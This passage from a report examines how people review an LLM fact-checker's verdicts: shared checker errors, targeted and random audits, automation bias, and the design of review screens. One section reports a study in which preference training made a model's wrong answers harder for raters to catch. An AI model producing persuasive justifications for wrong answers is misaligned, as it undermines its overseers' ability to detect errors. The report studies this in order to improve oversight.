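The case for sending disagreements to people therefore depends heavily on the simulated reviewers. It is also untested for checkers that read passages, where the reviewer's task might be easier because the relevant text is already on the screen.

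### Errors that two checkers share

Reviewing only disagreements assumes that verdicts are safe to accept when the checkers agree. GauntletScore, the system that Hobbs and Hinson sell, accepted a claim without consulting its third model when its two decision models both judged the claim to be supported with high confidence. This settled 5,911 of the 29,320 test claims (20%), and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. In another 175 cases, the two models outvoted the third, and they were right in only 144 (82%).

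The 98.7% also reflects an easy mix of claims, because 78% of the test claims were supported. The two models jointly confirmed 25.6% of the supported claims and 1.1% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, about 96% of their joint confirmations would be correct if half the claims were supported, but only 71% if one in ten were. An operator whose claims are rarely supported would still need people to review the joint confirmations.

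Agreement between models is much less reliable when the claims are harder and high confidence is not required. In do Rosario and Atef's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with the decision model Jev, the two disagreed on 75 of 495 claims. They agreed on the other 420, but 66 of those shared verdicts, about one in six, were wrong. GPT-6 Astra made about 108 errors in all, so a person who reviewed only the disagreements could have corrected about 42 of them and would have missed the other 66, or about three-fifths.

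Models share errors because they learn from similar text and read the same passage. Two models may both mark a well-known fact as supported when the passage never mentions it, or accept an unsupported claim because the passage contains most of the claim's words.

A person may give a better second opinion than another model. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The figure was 0.60 for Claude Sonnet and Gemini, but 0.41 for pairs of a human group and a model. This advantage disappears if people see only the claims on which the models disagree.

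A second checker also has to be accurate. If it is as weak as the second model that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tried, its disagreements with the first checker would send reviewers many false alarms.

### The weakest claim types

Choosing verdicts for review by claim type requires no second checker or confidence score, and it can reveal errors in high-confidence verdicts. On BioRED-Verify, the obvious candidates for review are claims of a positive correlation between a gene variant and a disease, which produced most of the false confirmations.

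| Confirmations reviewed | Errors found | Reviews per error | Wrong among the unreviewed rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266 variant–disease | 65 | 4 | 42 of 605 (7%) |
| 266 chosen at random | About 33 | 8 | About 74 of 605 (12%) |
| All 871 | 107 | 8 | None left |

The targeted review finds about twice as many errors as a random one of the same size. If reviewers remove the 65 errors, 5% of the remaining 806 confirmations will be wrong. Extending the review to the next-largest source of errors, positive correlations between chemicals and diseases, would mean checking another 190 confirmations to find only 14 more errors.

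If the aim is to recover missed confirmations, a different group needs attention. Among negative correlations between chemicals and diseases, 241 of the 518 unconfirmed triples had support, so nearly half of these verdicts were missed confirmations. Among positive variant–disease triples, 37 of the 210 unconfirmed triples had support.

Errors are sometimes spread more evenly. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), two experts reviewed 429 links that a language model had proposed between concepts in structured vocabularies. Precision was 84.6% for links within one subject area and 75.2% for links between areas, which correspond to 35 errors in 227 links and 50 in 202. Reviewing only the links between areas would cover 47% of the links and 59% of the errors, but 15% of the unreviewed links would be wrong.

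The calculation for BioRED-Verify uses the same data to pick the weakest group and to measure the benefit. On new material, a different group may be weakest, especially if the model, prompt or subject has changed. An operator should confirm the pattern on a fresh sample before leaving the other groups unread.

### Random audits

Auditing a random sample of confirmations finds relatively few errors, but it gives an estimate of how many there are in total. Every confirmation is equally likely to be sampled, so the sample can include errors that a model made confidently, that two models share, or that occur in a claim type nobody suspected.

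Suppose a person checks 200 confirmations from a large collection and finds 24 errors. The estimated share of wrong confirmations is *p* = 24/200 = 12%. With *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which runs from about 8% to 17%. If the collection has 100,000 confirmations, between about 8,000 and 17,000 of them are probably wrong, and the audit has removed 24.

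Halving the interval takes about four times as many reviews. An audit of 800 confirmations with the same error rate would give a range of about 10% to 14%. An audit of 200 that found no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 2%. This is often precise enough to decide with the cost rule whether fuller review is worthwhile.

For a very large collection, an audit may be the only practical form of human review. In the audit of GPTKB 2.0 by Hu and colleagues, people judged 4 of 200 triples to be false. The 95% interval for the share of false triples is about 0.8% to 5%, or roughly 300,000 to 1.9 million of the 38.4 million triples in the collection.

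Hu and colleagues also had a language model judge 1,000 triples, and it rated 0.5% as false. A larger sample narrows the interval but does not correct for the judge's mistakes. Without a description of each triple's subject, the judge rated 80.0% of triples as true, down from 92.8% with the description. Human auditors may face a similar problem if they see only a triple with an ambiguous name.

An audit also works well alongside a targeted review. On BioRED-Verify, a reviewer could read all 266 variant–disease confirmations and a random 200 of the other 605. The reviewer would find about 79 of the 107 false confirmations this way, compared with about 57 by choosing all 466 at random. The reviewer could also use the random 200 to estimate the error rate among the 405 unread confirmations.

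## Whether reviewers catch the checker's errors

Reviewers miss some of the errors in the verdicts they read, although the comparison of review strategies assumed that they notice them all. One reason is automation bias, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) define in *Confirmation bias* as the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to give too little weight to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. A reviewer who knows that a checker is usually right is susceptible to both.

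### How a justification can hide an error

The triple checker saves the model's reasoning with almost every verdict. When the verdict is a confirmation, the reasoning always supports acceptance by pointing to the words in the passage that match the claim. But most false confirmations occur because the passage leaves out part of the claim. In the bioluminescence case, GPT-4 filled such a gap from memory, and a reviewer who trusted its reply could have missed the gap. A citation makes this worse because it looks like proof but shows only that a source exists.

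Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether justifications help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. They split the right answers and the wrong answers by whether a rater had judged each one correctly without a justification, then averaged the raters' accuracy over the four groups with equal weight. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, so a high score requires catching errors.

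Across seven models and five sets of maths and factual questions, the more accurate models tended to get lower scores, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Training may contribute to this. After developers trained one small model to favour the better-rated answer in each of many pairs, raters caught 60% of its harder-to-spot arithmetic errors, down from 72%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help. On factual questions, scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when the justifications included warnings from a stronger model's separate fact-check.

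The raters in these tests were language models, except for 19 students who judged maths answers. The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. That difference, about 4 judgements in 152, is far too small to show that justifications harm human reviewers.

### Full documents, passages and explanations

A larger user study gives more direct evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the US public to check 15 answers that a language model had drawn from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% were plausible but incorrect answers that the researchers had asked the model to produce. One of these placed a Scottish study in Canada.

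Each participant had one of three aids, with 54 people in each group:

- the full article;
- the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer;
- a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate, without the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
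| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. Accepting a right answer adds equally to accuracy and to acceptance, so only the wrong answers separate the two figures. If participants catch a share *d* of the wrong answers, which are 30% of the total, then

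accuracy − acceptance = 0.3*d* − 0.3(1 − *d*).

For the explanation group, 80.8% − 86.5% = −5.7%, which gives a *d* of about 41%.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in errors caught is far too large to be. People shown explanations accepted nearly every answer, and their accuracy stayed respectable only because 70% of the answers were right. They were also as confident as the other groups, so reviewers' confidence can't be used to detect the problem.

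The explanations were one-sided because the model was prompted to justify each answer, although participants were told that an AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. An explanation that weighed both possibilities might do less harm. But the reasoning stored with a confirmation is also one-sided, so the study matches the situation of someone reviewing confirmations.

The aid made little difference to accuracy on short facts such as a location. But for answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats, people with the full article were more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues therefore regard passages as a good compromise for simple checks and suggest the whole document for complex ones.

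A triple is a short fact, so explanations may mislead its reviewers less than the 41% implies. But a checker's false confirmations are errors the model has already missed, so they may be harder to spot than an error such as placing a Scottish study in Canada.

### What imperfect review does to precision and recall

Suppose that reviewers with the skills of these participants read all 871 confirmations on BioRED-Verify and delete any that they judge wrong.

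| Reviewers see | False confirmations deleted (of 107) | Correct confirmations deleted (of 764) | Precision afterwards | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 88% | 44% |
| Full article | 79 | 70 | 96% | 40% |
| Three paragraphs | 86 | 121 | 97% | 37% |
| Explanation | 43 | 15 | 92% | 44% |

With the paragraphs, reviewers would delete more correct confirmations than false ones, just as the recruited researchers in the experiment by Tsaneva and colleagues deleted more correct triples than incorrect ones. That may be acceptable if a false confirmation does much more harm than a missed one, but the number of correct confirmations deleted for each false one rises as the checker improves. If only 1 confirmation in 100 were wrong, these reviewers would delete about 20 correct ones for every false one. A second person could recheck the deletions, which in the BioRED-Verify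 example would mean rereading about a quarter of the confirmations.

Explanations make each review faster but do not reduce the time spent per error caught. If one in eight confirmations were false, reviewers would spend about five and a half minutes per error caught when given the paragraphs, and about eight and a half minutes when given either the full article or an explanation.

### Research after seeing the answer

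A conscientious reviewer might look for further evidence instead of relying on what the screen shows. Recchia and colleagues tested two versions of this on two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always correct.

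In one study, 192 people each answered four questions, questioned a language model in a chat and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the model's 75%. The model had been wrong on one of each person's four questions, and only 72 people (38%) got that question right. For 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat.

Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

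The other study allowed far more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer written by GPT-4 and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Freelancers without the suggestions were right 74% of the time, and those with them were right 73% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

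The searches also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A bonus of $15 per correct answer, offered to 39 of them, did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias. When participants found that one detail of an answer was correct, they may have trusted the rest of it more.

The design cannot rule out a simpler cause, that the web pages were misleading or hard for a layperson to understand. Ten people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 other participants and two did very badly, so the group is too small to show whether the pages were the cause. Comparing a triple with one paragraph is also easier than researching a question on the web, because the evidence is already on the screen.

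### When the model is the better judge

Reviewers' mistakes can also be a reason to rely less on reviewers. Google DeepMind's checker was right 87.7% of the time on the 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers that Jain and colleagues used, while individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time. The raters were not professional fact-checkers, and more practised raters reached 82.7% in a later round.

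Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a majority vote of recruited participants.

In the study by Thakur and colleagues, even judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, a judge found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Judges also made the opposite error, marking sentences as fully supported by passages that did not support them. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these judges relied on what they already knew about the topic. A human reviewer can therefore make the same error as a model that answers from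 memory.

Two careful people may also disagree. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that two graduate students who labelled the same 200 claims agreed on 73.0% of them, while the small model GPT-5 nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and the other on 77.0%. If each claim has one right label, at least one student was wrong on each of the 54 claims they disagreed on.

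Judges agree much more when they have a correct answer to compare against. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a Gemini model and two people graded 400 short answers against reference answers. Agreement between every pair of graders was at least 0.93, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement over claims may therefore come from weighing the evidence rather than carelessness.

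Reviewers add value whenever they catch the model's errors, even if the model is more accurate than they are, but there may be few errors they can catch. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right and 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

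### Designing the review screen

Jain and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on what to show reviewers. Their checker produces search results, quotes from web pages, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, and they showed different parts of this output to different groups of raters. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters only the search results and quotes raised their accuracy to 73.3%, and no other combination improved it significantly.

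| Raters' accuracy | Without help | With search results and quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that the checker judged correctly | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Sentences that the checker judged wrongly | 61.5% | 64.0% |

Showing raters the quotes improved their accuracy when the checker was right and did not reduce it when the checker was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters on the sentences it had misjudged. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also reduced accuracy when the checker was wrong. Showing arguments for both verdicts avoided this drop but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because raters had so much to read.

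The results of this experiment and the one by Irons and colleagues both support showing reviewers the claim and the passage without the model's verdict, reasoning or confidence. A link to the full source would help with claims that need more context. Combining several reviewers' judgements also helps. In a follow-up test with quotes, individual raters were right 75% of the time on the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right 85% of the time.

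The best information to show reviewers may change as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised raters, showing the quotes no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help.

Reviewers can still reject a model's verdict after seeing it. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, judges gave the same rating as GPT-4o for 56% of sentences when they worked unaided and for 72% when they saw its rating first. The two conditions used different topics, so seeing the rating may not explain the whole increase. But judges changed GPT-4o's rating from "full support" to "no support" for 6.3% of sentences when they saw it, and disagreed with it in the same way for 5.9% when they worked unaided. Seeing the rating therefore seems to have affected mainly the borderline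 cases.

Other changes follow from the ways in which reviewers fail, but none of these studies tested them on fact-checking:

- **Show the passage before the verdict.** The reviewer would record a judgement, then see the model's verdict and reasoning and have a chance to reconsider. Recchia and colleagues list delayed display among the remedies that others have proposed, and Jain and colleagues cite work on other tasks in which an initial decision reduced over-reliance. Zhu and colleagues caution that such measures have made people rely less on AI without making them better at choosing when to rely on it.
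- **Check each part of the triple.** The reviewer would mark the words that support the subject, the relation and the object. This targets the partial matches behind most of the triple checker's false confirmations. Xu and colleagues tried a related method, splitting questions into smaller ones, and human accuracy rose by 10 points on a small set of factual questions. But participants in that test also saw the model's proposed answers.
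- **Mix in other claims.** Hiding the verdict achieves little if the reviewer knows that the queue contains only confirmations. Adding claims that the checker did not confirm, and some that the operator knows to be unsupported, would make the verdict harder to guess.

Planting known errors would also measure the share that reviewers catch, which is an input to the cost rule for review. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted errors should come from false confirmations found in earlier audits, because random substitutions are easier to spot and would make reviewers seem more reliable than they are.
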